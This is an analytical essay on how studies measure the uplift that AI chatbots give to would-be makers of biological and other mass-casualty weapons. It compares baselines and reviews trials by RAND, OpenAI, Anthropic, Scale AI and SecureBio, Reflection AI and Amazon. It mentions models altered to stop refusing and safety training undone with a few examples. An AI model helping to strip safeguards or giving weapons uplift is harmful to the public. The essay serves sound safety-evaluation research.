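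How much an error sets the user back depends on how soon they notice it. Someone making yoghurt sees the result in the morning and can try again having lost only some milk, so even a chatbot that is often wrong may save time overall. When an experiment takes weeks, or the failure leaves no visible sign, a wrong answer can set the user back much further. The scientist who got virus instructions from Deep Research thought they would help despite their mistakes, perhaps partly because an expert who has spotted the mistakes can correct them before starting.

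These limits support the distinction that Anthropic's Sanderford drew between plausible text and what someone would need to act. That person would need steps that are correct, complete, suited to the available materials and within their ability to carry out. Reading a transcript is a poor way to check this. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told The New York Times that some of the chatbots' ideas for spreading infection were "remarkably creative and realistic", but he was judging the text, not the results of following it. Sanderford's argument has the same weakness, because calling a recipe plausible text does not show that it would fail.

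In 2023, Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and it gave him accurate instructions, including which raw materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces into test tubes, and a colleague took them to a meeting at the White House. But Esvelt is a genetic engineer who could tell that the instructions were accurate, and he did not assemble anything, so his demonstration is little evidence of what a novice could have done with the same conversation.

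### Finding out which kinds of help matter

Users' impressions are weak evidence of whether a chatbot helps. After the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that performed as well as they had would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they did not currently use language models in their work.

A better method is to take away one kind of help at a time and count how many people finish the task. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends assessments with "clear control variables" and realistic conditions. For example, researchers could give a search engine to four groups of 1,000 beginners making yoghurt. The first group would have no other help, the second would also have a glossary of technical terms, the third a chatbot that answers only what they ask, and the fourth an unrestricted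 chatbot.

Suppose that yoghurt sets for 400 people using search alone, 420 with the glossary, 480 with the restricted chatbot and 600 with the unrestricted one. The unrestricted chatbot produces 200 more successes than search alone, and losing 120 of those when it can't raise points the user did not ask about would be good evidence that unprompted advice matters. The glossary's 20 extra successes could easily be chance, so they would give little reason to think that missing vocabulary was holding people back. The different kinds of help may overlap, so their effects need not add up. For example, a beginner who knew more of the vocabulary might have found the warning about heat-treated yoghurt without the chatbot's help.

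Researchers could test the other kinds of help in the same way. They could give people the right pages, already sorted. If that closed most of the gap with chatbot users, the chatbot's main contribution would be choosing between sources. To test diagnosis separately, they could give everyone a jar that had failed for a known reason and count how many people identified the cause. They could also tell a group what had gone wrong and have them try again. If most of that group still failed, better diagnosis would not have helped them much, and the skill-barrier claim would be right about that task.

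## The choice of baseline

Every group in the imagined yoghurt experiment had a search engine, so the results would show how much each kind of help adds to search, but not how a chatbot compares with a cookery teacher. The claim that a model adds nothing is neither true nor false until the person making it says what they are comparing the model with.

Suppose 5% of beginners can repair a stopped clock with a search engine, 10% with a chatbot, and 20% with a clockmaker at their side. The chatbot's uplift is 5 percentage points if the baseline is the search engine and minus 10 if it is the clockmaker. A newspaper could accurately report either that AI doubles a beginner's chances or that it falls well short of a human teacher.

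The number of beginners who can consult a clockmaker also matters. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 can, and the other 950 have only search. Ten of the 50 and about 48 of the 950 repair their clocks, about 58 in total. Then everyone gets the chatbot. The 50 stay with their clockmakers and still repair 10 clocks, but the 950 now repair 95. The total rises to 105, even though beginners using the chatbot succeed only half as often as those with a clockmaker.

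### Studies with no comparison

Early experiments on chatbots and biological weapons often had no baseline. In the exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students used chatbots to list pandemic viruses, but no other students tried the same task with Google. Policy papers still cited the exercise as evidence that chatbots make biological attacks easier.

In autumn 2023 a blogger who writes as 1a3orn attacked this practice in *Propaganda or Science*, a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers. 1a3orn had followed up the biology citations in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release with open weights, and a surprising number of its biology citations led back to the student exercise. Several AI researchers shared the post, according to Semafor's *Why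 AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

1a3orn wanted anyone who proposes a ban to have evidence that people cannot easily get the same information elsewhere, which 1a3orn called the Principle of Substitution, and that missing information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon, the Blocker Principle. These principles shift the burden of proof to critics of open models, who have to refute both the equivalence claim and the skill-barrier claim.

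A second experiment, which appeared while 1a3orn was writing, also did not test how far its participants would have got with search alone. People with some training in biology questioned two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, one of which the researchers had altered so that it would not refuse. The participants found several, but not all, of the steps towards obtaining a historic pandemic virus. The researchers had already worked out the full list from public sources, but that showed only what experts could do without a model.

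The researchers wrote that they were claiming only that models make information quicker and simpler to understand, not that models provide information people couldn't get otherwise. 1a3orn answered that if nobody had invented web search until 2020, biosecurity researchers could have written the same paragraph about Google, which saves people from searching printed journals. Few readers would have concluded that governments should outlaw search engines. This is a good argument against banning a tool just because it makes information easier to use. But it implies that Google would have given uplift over printed journals, so it bears on premise 4, that only added risk justifies restricting a model, or on how much added risk should count. It does not support premise 2, that people could use the public sources about as well.

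Some of the people 1a3orn criticised accepted the point about control groups. A SecureBio employee who commented on *Propaganda or Science* agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increased risk, and wanted the second experiment repeated with "a no-LLM control group". Other commenters objected that the policy paper was about future models, so the weakness of 2023 models was irrelevant.

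1a3orn's own evidence that the information was easy to find was also weak. It consisted of "a handful of Google searches" by someone who had already read the chatbots' answers and so knew what to look for. The criticism showed that nobody had measured uplift, but not whether there was any.

### The added-risk framework

A few months later, in February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the demand for a comparison into a procedure. It measures how much open-weight models increase the harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

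1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government agency would go about it differently.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Fraudsters sent scam emails long before language models could write them.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of added risk, given that risk and those defences. A model that repeats a Wikipedia article duplicates an existing risk, and a filter that stops scam emails may stop them whoever wrote them.
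5. Judge how easily people could defend against whatever is new, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second step sets the baseline, and the fourth step measures against it. A study can complete the first step in alarming detail without providing any evidence on the fourth.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The biosecurity study among the seven was the Llama 2 experiment that 1a3orn had criticised. They judged that it identified a threat but lacked both an account of the existing risk and evidence of added risk. They said that an incomplete analysis was not necessarily flawed, but that these studies were not enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk to society. The review also did not show that the added risk was zero.

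The 25 co-authors include employees of Meta and Hugging Face, companies with a stake in open models, but the framework does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open models let people without Photoshop skills make them, and existing defences were weak.

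The judgement on software shows why the sixth step matters. It relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Mythos is not an open-weight model, so it does not refute the judgement, but applying a finding about the models of early 2024 to those of 2026 requires checking the assumptions again.

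The framework also lets the analyst choose the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues mostly compare open models with the status quo, but they allow other baselines, even hypothetical ones. For example, an analyst can compare an open release with a closed release of the same model. In that case, they say, the analyst should examine how well the closed model's safeguards work rather than assume it is safe.

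### Web search

Most experiments use web search as the baseline. The table of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows that RAND and OpenAI both compared people who had a model and the web with people who had only the web. Because both groups could search, this design isolates what a chatbot does beyond returning pages.

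People on both sides of the argument accept search as a baseline. Zuckerberg proposed it, and 1a3orn found it missing. It is also realistic, since anyone can search for free without explaining why. A model usually looks more useful when compared with search than with the other baselines, because search leaves a novice the most work to do.

However, a search baseline can be unexpectedly strong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Scale AI and SecureBio in which a few participants found questions from two public tests posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one test and told participants not to look at the answers for the other. A participant who finds the answer key scores well without learning anything an attacker could use, which makes the model's uplift look smaller than it is.

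Search also covers more than text. In a laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site, both groups of beginners, with and without chatbots, named YouTube as the most helpful resource (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). A baseline limited to written web pages would have excluded it.

### Textbooks and papers

1a3orn asked whether a model would still speed up an attacker who had the internet plus biology textbooks or a subscription to some academic journals. Giving people good sources removes most of the work of finding them, so any uplift that remains comes from the model explaining the material and applying it to the task.

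Zhang and colleagues came close to such a test in one of their tasks, a virology design problem. They gave the novices the published paper describing the method they needed but did not give it to the models, which had to find suitable literature themselves. The researchers point out that this made the task more like interpreting a paper, with or without a model, than searching the literature, and that it probably reduced the uplift they could measure.

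A baseline that gives the control group the relevant paper favours the claim that models add little. An attacker can buy a textbook, and a student can read most journals through a university, but an attacker also has to work out which paper is the right one, and that is much of the difficulty. A control group that starts with the paper has already had expert help from the researcher who chose it.

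### A human expert or tutor

Comparing a model with a teacher shows whether the model can replace the help that beginners usually get from people. Zhang and colleagues worry that models could change the risk by offering expert-level support on tasks that have historically required an expert's help. Sceptics use the same comparison to play down the concern. One commenter on *Propaganda or Science*, with a degree in molecular biology, thought that a would-be bioterrorist should enrol on an undergraduate microbiology course, which would teach most of the practical skills and provide access to equipment. 1a3orn mentioned community workshops that teach gene editing to beginners.

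A good human teacher is a high baseline. The chatbot's uplift was negative when the baseline was the clockmaker. A teacher in the same room can also watch a beginner's hands and demonstrate what to do, which matters most where the skill-barrier claim is strongest.

But few attackers could use everything in this baseline. An expert's time costs money, and a degree course takes years. More importantly, asking an expert exposes the person who asks. If a stranger asks a virologist for help with a dangerous virus, the virologist may ask why, refuse, or call the police. A biology course is safer because its questions look innocent, but innocent questions don't cover the most dangerous steps. A chatbot company can also refuse requests, monitor accounts and report users, but nobody does this for an open-weight model running on its user's own computer. The example of the clocks therefore applies more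 strongly to weapons, because most people who wish to cause harm have no expert to ask.

Some attackers do have colleagues. The doctor arrested in Gujarat had a medical education, and his alleged group had its own literature on poisons. For someone like him, web search alone would be too low a baseline. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends defining uplift using an explicit risk model, which describes who might do what and how. The description of the attacker then determines the baseline, so researchers are less free to pick one that gives the result they want.

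Studies also use experts as a standard of comparison. Zhang and colleagues compared their novices with experts who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and could use any resource except language models or colleagues. Novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This suggests that a model can raise a novice to an expert's level on written questions, but it does not measure how much better the novice would have done with an expert to ask.

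### Other AI models

A company that is about to release a model can compare it with those already available to isolate what the new release adds. Developers of open-weight models favour this method, including Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI published with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, advises developers to compare a release with existing tools and proprietary models. According to the framework, a release that only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere adds minimal net risk.

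Comparing a model with its competitors pushes the answer towards zero more strongly than any other baseline, because competing models tend to have similar abilities. How realistic the comparison is depends on which competitor is chosen. An attacker can use a rival open-weight model if it will run on hardware they can get, but Tse and colleagues note that the largest ones take substantial computing power and technical skill to run and modify. A closed model is easier to use, but its maker can refuse requests and monitor use. Two models with equal knowledge may therefore not be equally useful to an attacker.

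Using other chatbots as the baseline also changes the claim. A model can be no better than other chatbots and still be much better than Google, if the other chatbots are too. A company that shows only that its model is no better than other chatbots has not shown that the model adds nothing to information online.

### What the control groups were allowed

| Study | What the comparison group could use | What it could not use |
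|---|---|---|
| Active Site (Hong and colleagues) | Search engines, databases, online textbooks, videos, and forums to read | Chatbots, AI search summaries, email, chat, and posting on forums |
| Scale AI and SecureBio (Zhang and colleagues), novices | Ordinary web search and other information sources, plus the key paper in one task | Any language model, including AI search summaries |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, experts | Any resource not ruled out | Language models and colleagues |
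| Reflection AI | Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model | Anything else, including web search |

Active Site enforced its rules with firewalls and locked-down laptops, and told participants not to study the tasks at home. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in its control group reported occasionally using AI tools. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

The ban on forum posts and messages was meant to stop participants from getting outside help. A real beginner could post a question under a false name and might get an answer, so the rule made the control group weaker than a real person without a chatbot. That should have made the chatbots look better, but Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people completed the main sequence of tasks, so the rule cannot explain that result.

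The same consideration applies in the opposite direction to the study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. That advantage might shrink if the control group could also consult a friend who knew some biology.

### Beam against Kimi K3

Before releasing its open-weight model Beam, Reflection AI ran a trial with people who had no science background and at most an undergraduate education. Twenty completed the exercise, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only their assigned model and without knowing which one it was. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria, and part of the score depended on how far a plan got through the necessary stages.

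The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Both medians were zero because nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi group's mean would have been about 1.1.

Reflection AI sees a slight safety advantage for Beam here, but cautions that the difference is not statistically significant, that one person can shift a group's average a long way, that the trial covered only one virus, and that written plans do not test laboratory skill. It treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several. Its firmest conclusion is that neither model "offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

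Measuring uplift normally requires a group that uses neither model, and the trial had none. The low scores partly make up for that. If no plan can score below zero, Beam raised its users' average score by at most 0.4 points compared with using nothing at all. This limit is uncertain, because another ten people might include someone like the Kimi user who scored 56. It also applies only to people who use the model alone, whereas an attacker could use a model and a search engine together.

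Beam's users may have scored lower partly because it refused more of their requests, though Reflection AI does not report whether that happened. On a SecureBio test of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. The difference in users' scores may have little to do with the models' knowledge, since Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test.

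If it did, Beam's advantage may not last. Tse and colleagues warn that anyone with the weights can undo safety training with a few harmful examples. They want developers to assess what a skilled, well-funded team could get out of a model after modifying it, but the trial tested only a version that Reflection AI had prepared.

### A baseline that moves

Researchers can no longer assume that a search engine is free of AI, because Google shows AI-written summaries with its results. Active Site had to block these summaries, and Scale AI's participants had to use a setting that hides them. Both control groups were therefore using something like the internet of a few years ago, while an attacker would have no reason to turn the summaries off.

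Blocking AI summaries in search results shows what language models as a whole add to the older internet, while leaving them on shows what a chatbot adds to search as it now is. Say 5% of beginners can repair a clock using search without summaries, and 10% can with a chatbot. If the summaries raised the search group's success rate to 8%, the chatbot's measured uplift would fall from 5 points to 2, even though more beginners could now repair a clock using search.

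The wording of company policies can hide the choice of baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for dangerous capability, which counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". If those tools include other companies' chatbots, the baseline rises every time a competitor releases a better one.

A company that compares each model with the previous best may find only a small increase every time. If the success rate starts at 5% and each of ten releases raises it by a tenth, it is 5.5% after the first release and about 13% after the tenth, because 1.1 multiplied by itself ten times is about 2.6. A rule that allowed any release that raised the previous rate by no more than a tenth would have approved all ten.

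Small steps are also very hard to detect. Researchers would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need about 200 per group to detect the whole rise from 5% to 13%. If each new model were compared only with its predecessor, ten trials in a row could find no significant difference while the success rate more than doubled.

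Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk over successive releases can add up to a large one even when each looks acceptable on its own, and they want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. One way to do this is to keep a fixed baseline alongside the moving one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk without any language models as its baseline, and estimates it largely from how often similar events happened in the past. The record of biological attacks is short, so the estimate for them will be rough, but it does not rise when another company releases a model.

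A fixed baseline has a practical weakness, because no company can bring back the world before language models. If Kimi K3 is already on thousands of computers, an attacker who cannot get Beam can use Kimi K3, so withholding Beam achieves little. This argument is strong when the models are equally capable and the attacker can run either. Kimi K3 will also remain available, because no one can recall open weights. The argument does not apply to the first company to release a model of a given ability, since attackers have no equivalent to download.

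The claim also depends on treating other companies' decisions as settled. Suppose two companies have equally good unreleased models, either of which would raise the success rate from 5% to 10%. Each company can correctly say that its own release will add nothing once the other model is out. But together the two releases double the success rate, which would stay at 5% if both companies held back.

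*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an online essay, uses this joint comparison. It estimates that openly releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody releases such a model openly and closed models have good safeguards. The essay calls the estimate quite uncertain, and it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are. But even if the estimate were exactly right, releasing one more model could add almost no deaths once an equally capable one was available. A company deciding alone can take its competitors' models as given, but a government that regulates all the companies has to consider the combined effect of their models.

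## Studies of planning and written biology tasks

In most experiments on chatbots and weapons, people write either a plan for an attack or answers to hard biology questions. These written tasks are cheaper and safer than laboratory work, and they directly test premise 2, that a person could use the public sources about as well as the model. They barely test the skill-barrier claim, because someone who writes a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

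### The classroom exercise of 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), by Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, describes the student exercise that policy papers often cited. Students and instructors who were not scientists formed three groups of three or four. They had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. Each group spent an hour at one computer asking GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and other chatbots how someone might cause such a pandemic, then reported its findings.

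The exercise had no control group, and participants could use search engines on their own devices, so some of what they found may have come from ordinary search. Soice and colleagues call the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and do not claim that it was rigorous. They thought it safe to publish partly because the accessible pathogens were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if released.

### RAND's planning teams

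*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, January 2024) describes an experiment in which 12 teams of three people played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team served as a control and had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023. Each team was meant to include a strategist, someone with experience of biology and someone with experience of chatbots, so the participants were not novices in the usual sense. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours on the plan.

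Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers called a plan's overall score its viability and calculated it as the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores, which is the square root of their product. This penalises lopsided plans, so one with scores of 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, while one with two 3s gets 3.

| Resources | Teams | Biological score | Operational score | Viability |
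|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
| Internet and chatbot A | 4 | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 |
| Internet and chatbot B | 4 | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 |

On average, the teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower than the teams without one. If chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in about 64% of such experiments (p = 0.64). The 12 published scores imply a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 points would be almost a quarter of the internet-only average. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they could have detected only differences of about one point and would have needed ten times as many teams to confirm a difference of 0.22.

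Three extra teams brought the total to 15. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last even though they had a chatbot. The third team knew chatbots well but lacked experience in biology and operations, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. Only four experts graded that plan, and it did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers attributed its success to diligent reading of academic papers rather than to the chatbot. That supports the claim that the models of 2023 added nothing beyond information already online, and it suggests that who was on a team mattered more than whether the team had a chatbot.

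The scores reflect the chatbots' safeguards and the users' patience as well as the chatbots' knowledge. Chatbot A declined many detailed questions, and one of its teams gave up and went back to Google. Chatbot B answered more freely, but its teams lost time checking its answers. The researchers did not test a model without safeguards.

The researchers also read the chat logs and concluded that the worst outputs "generally mirror information readily available on the internet". They checked this claim about availability the same way Google's experts checked Esvelt's chats, by looking up answers they already had. The comparison of scores is better evidence about uplift because some teams had to find the information themselves.

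In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) quoted RAND's announcement that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". He thought this might overstate the results, because the teams had only written plans. The report states more cautiously that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI published an experiment in the same month. It recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, who worked alone. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Their tasks covered five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI compared the accuracy, completeness and innovation of the answers, the time taken, and how difficult participants found the tasks.

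OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. The paper concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that the difference was too small to be conclusive. An online post that quoted these gains was nevertheless titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*, OpenAI also said that information on biological hazards was "relatively easy" to find online without AI.

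The gains were not statistically significant because OpenAI had applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each test when a study runs many. A study that makes 25 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level has a 72% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if no real differences exist. The correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 25 would be tested at the 0.2% level.

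Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting the abilities of language models, called the correction needless and inappropriate. He argued that it was meant for studies that test many hypotheses, while this one mainly tested whether a model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had probably underreported a real effect unintentionally. He also objected that a study with only 25 people in each condition could not prove that GPT-4 had no effect.

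Marcus is right that the correction makes real differences harder to detect in a small study. With 25 people per group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). If they correct for 25 comparisons, the difference has to be about 1.1 standard deviations for them to have the same chance. But the results were already out when Marcus argued about which test mattered, and corrections exist partly to stop people from choosing tests after seeing the results. The fairest reading is that GPT-4 may have helped a little, and may have helped experts more than students.

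### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic found larger gains in 2025. Participants in its planning trials scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4, according to the review of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Zhang and colleagues add that results like these contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

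Each condition had only eight to ten people, and Anthropic reported the ratios without a significance test. A ratio from groups this small can depend heavily on one person. For example, if eight people without a model scored 20 each and eight people with a model averaged 50.6, the ratio would be 2.53. If one person in the first group had scored 80 instead, that group's average would have been 27.5 and the ratio 1.84.

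A ratio also doesn't show the starting point. Increases from 2% to 5% and from 30% to 76% both give a ratio of about 2.5, but in the first case nearly everyone still fails. Anthropic did not treat the trials as proof of serious danger, though it expressed more concern about its current models in its September 2026 report.

### Scale AI and SecureBio's novices

The February 2026 study by Scale AI and SecureBio gave novices more time and a choice of models. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, switching between working with and without models. This design partly compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability matter less. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in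 Python. Most of this group did a single long task, either with or without models.

Participants in the model condition could use several models together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added partway through. They could also ask Gemini Deep Research for one report an hour. The control group had only ordinary search.

In the study's adjusted figures, accuracy rose from about 5% in the control group to over 17% among novices with models, or roughly three and a half times. That is a large difference, though people with models still got most answers wrong. The headline result, that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds rather than of success rates. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, close to the adjusted figure.

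On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with search and 27.7% with models, while experts with search scored 22.2%. Random guessing would get a question with five true-or-false statements right about 3% of the time, so novices with search did only slightly better than chance. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with search and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%.

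Novices with models scored lower than the experts on only one of the four tests with expert scores, molecular biology, where the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. The experts were at a disadvantage on the other three tests because they spent at most 30 minutes on a question, while novices could spend an hour and a half on each test. But extra time probably does not explain the gap between the novices with models and the control group, since both had the same limits. The control group's scores hardly rose as the session went on, while the model group's scores rose on most tests.

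The models often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices using models. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the best model scored 60.5% and novices using models scored 42.2%. One likely reason is that people did not know when to trust the models. About 83% of participants with models tried to verify their answers, and about half were unsure which model to believe when the models disagreed. Participants who deferred to the models tended to score higher, possibly because novices who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one lose points by correcting the model.

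The pattern reversed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, this was one of the two tests whose questions a few participants had found online, so the comparison is less reliable than the others.

When participants named the most useful help they had received, 35% chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information, and only 12% chose spotting errors. But in the written answers, people with models corrected major errors more often, by an estimated 37 percentage points, though they did not do significantly more research or explaining of their own. Zhang and colleagues think error correction may explain more of the uplift than information gathering does. If so, the main benefit is help with troubleshooting, which a search engine does least well. However, an AI system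 labelled the answers, and the 37-point estimate is uncertain, with an interval of about 6 to 67 points.

The finding that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards comes from the same labelling. Participants who never mentioned a refusal were counted as having had no difficulty, so the figure shows that few were bothered enough by safeguards to write about them. Some participants may have asked questions that no safeguard was supposed to stop.

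The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had models, which the researchers could not disguise. Ten people answered most of the written questions, so that evidence is narrower than readers might assume from the number 57. Most of them earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had less reason to cheat but also less reason to persevere. A determined attacker with only a search engine might do better than a paid participant who could stop after half an hour without progress.

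Models did not help on every task. The average score on one programming task was 77.8% with models and 16.7% without, but both groups scored zero on another.

### When novices already had the paper

One part of the study, the Long-Form Virology task, gave a quite different result. Fifteen novices with programming experience worked for up to 13 hours on a virus design problem. They spent the first two hours reading the key paper, which the researchers provided, and then did six exercises based on it. The control group, which worked without models, scored 58.2% and the model group scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The control group did better on three of the exercises and the model group on one.

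Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' advantage disappeared because the novices only had to interpret the paper, not find it. If they are right, premise 2 fails mainly when people have to find and choose sources, and holds fairly well once a capable person has the right document. One member of the control group wrote that a model felt less necessary on this task than on tasks that needed more searching.

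The explanation is plausible but untested. Checking it would require another group that did the same task without the paper. The study also had seven or eight people in each condition, so it could have detected only a large effect. In the last exercise, the instructions left out a section worth three of the ten marks, so the researchers marked people on the other seven. Both groups had the same instructions, so the omission should not have favoured either, but it makes comparisons with the models' own scores unreliable. Those scores are also problematic because two of the four models refused most or all of the questions, and each refusal counted as zero.

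### Amazon's 527 planners

Amazon's July 2026 study is much larger, with 527 participants, and covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Amazon ran it with the firm Nemesys Insights on a model it had not yet released. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological groups had completed at least one college course in the field but had not finished a degree in it. The nuclear group had no minimum education requirement. The researchers excluded complete beginners from the other three groups because they thought beginners could not act on a model's advice. They excluded trained scientists because scientists could already plan an attack without a model.

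Each participant wrote a plan for a scenario that fixed the weapon, the target and the budget. Three scenarios featured a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to harm at least 100 people. The nuclear scenario featured a smuggler with $75,000 who had to obtain and move material, with no weapon to design. The researchers divided the participants in each field into three groups of roughly 35 to 50:

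- The first group planned for six hours with web search, then returned on a second day and spent four hours revising its plans with the model.
- The second group planned with web search and did not return.
- The third group had the model from the start and did not return.

To measure help with planning from scratch, the researchers compared the third group's plans with everyone's first-day plans written with search. To measure help with revision, they compared the first group's plans before and after it got access to the model. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or security scored each plan without knowing whether a model had helped.

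The researchers counted uplift on a measure as material only if the improvement was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the length of the scale, both for planning from scratch and for revision. Only radiological plans met these conditions, and the researchers describe that result as slightly above the threshold.

| Field | Work with the model that experts rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon or material | Material uplift |
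|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The estimated chances are averages for plans written or revised with the model, using whichever expert panel was less optimistic. They are opinions about written plans that nobody tried to carry out.

The model's effect sometimes differed between planning and revision. Chemical plans improved on operational measures but not technical ones when people revised them with the model. In at least one field, the effects on planning and revision were both statistically significant but in opposite directions. A model can apparently help someone start a plan but make an existing plan worse, or the reverse.

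In the revision comparison, nobody revised a plan using search alone. People who spend another four hours on a plan would probably improve it even without a model, and the measured uplift includes that improvement. This error makes uplift look larger, so it cannot explain why three fields fell short. It weakens the radiological result, although that result also required a significant difference between separate groups that planned from scratch.

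Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused the radiological result, and updated its content filters. Amazon reports that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The original finding therefore applies to a version that Amazon never released to the public.

### Expert-level advice without better plans

69% of the chemical work could reach expert level and the model could still give no material uplift, because the two findings measure different things. For the 69%, experts judged whether the instruction was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. They gave this rating only to work done with the model, so there is no control group for it. Material uplift depends on how much better the finished plans were than plans written with search.

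Suppose 100 beginners plan a vegetable garden with a chatbot and another 100 plan one with a search engine. A horticulture lecturer reads the chatbot conversations and rates 69 of them as good as her own teaching. Judges then score the plans out of ten, and the averages are 6.1 with the chatbot and 5.9 with search. The chatbot group's plans are barely better, even though the lecturer rated most of the conversations as highly as her own teaching. Perhaps beginners can learn nearly as much from gardening websites, or perhaps they left the chatbot's best advice out of their plans.

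Amazon's chemical result is some of the best evidence for the equivalence claim. It suggests that a model can produce an impressive transcript while helping its users only about as much as search would. Critics who judge a chatbot by its transcripts alone cannot rule this out.

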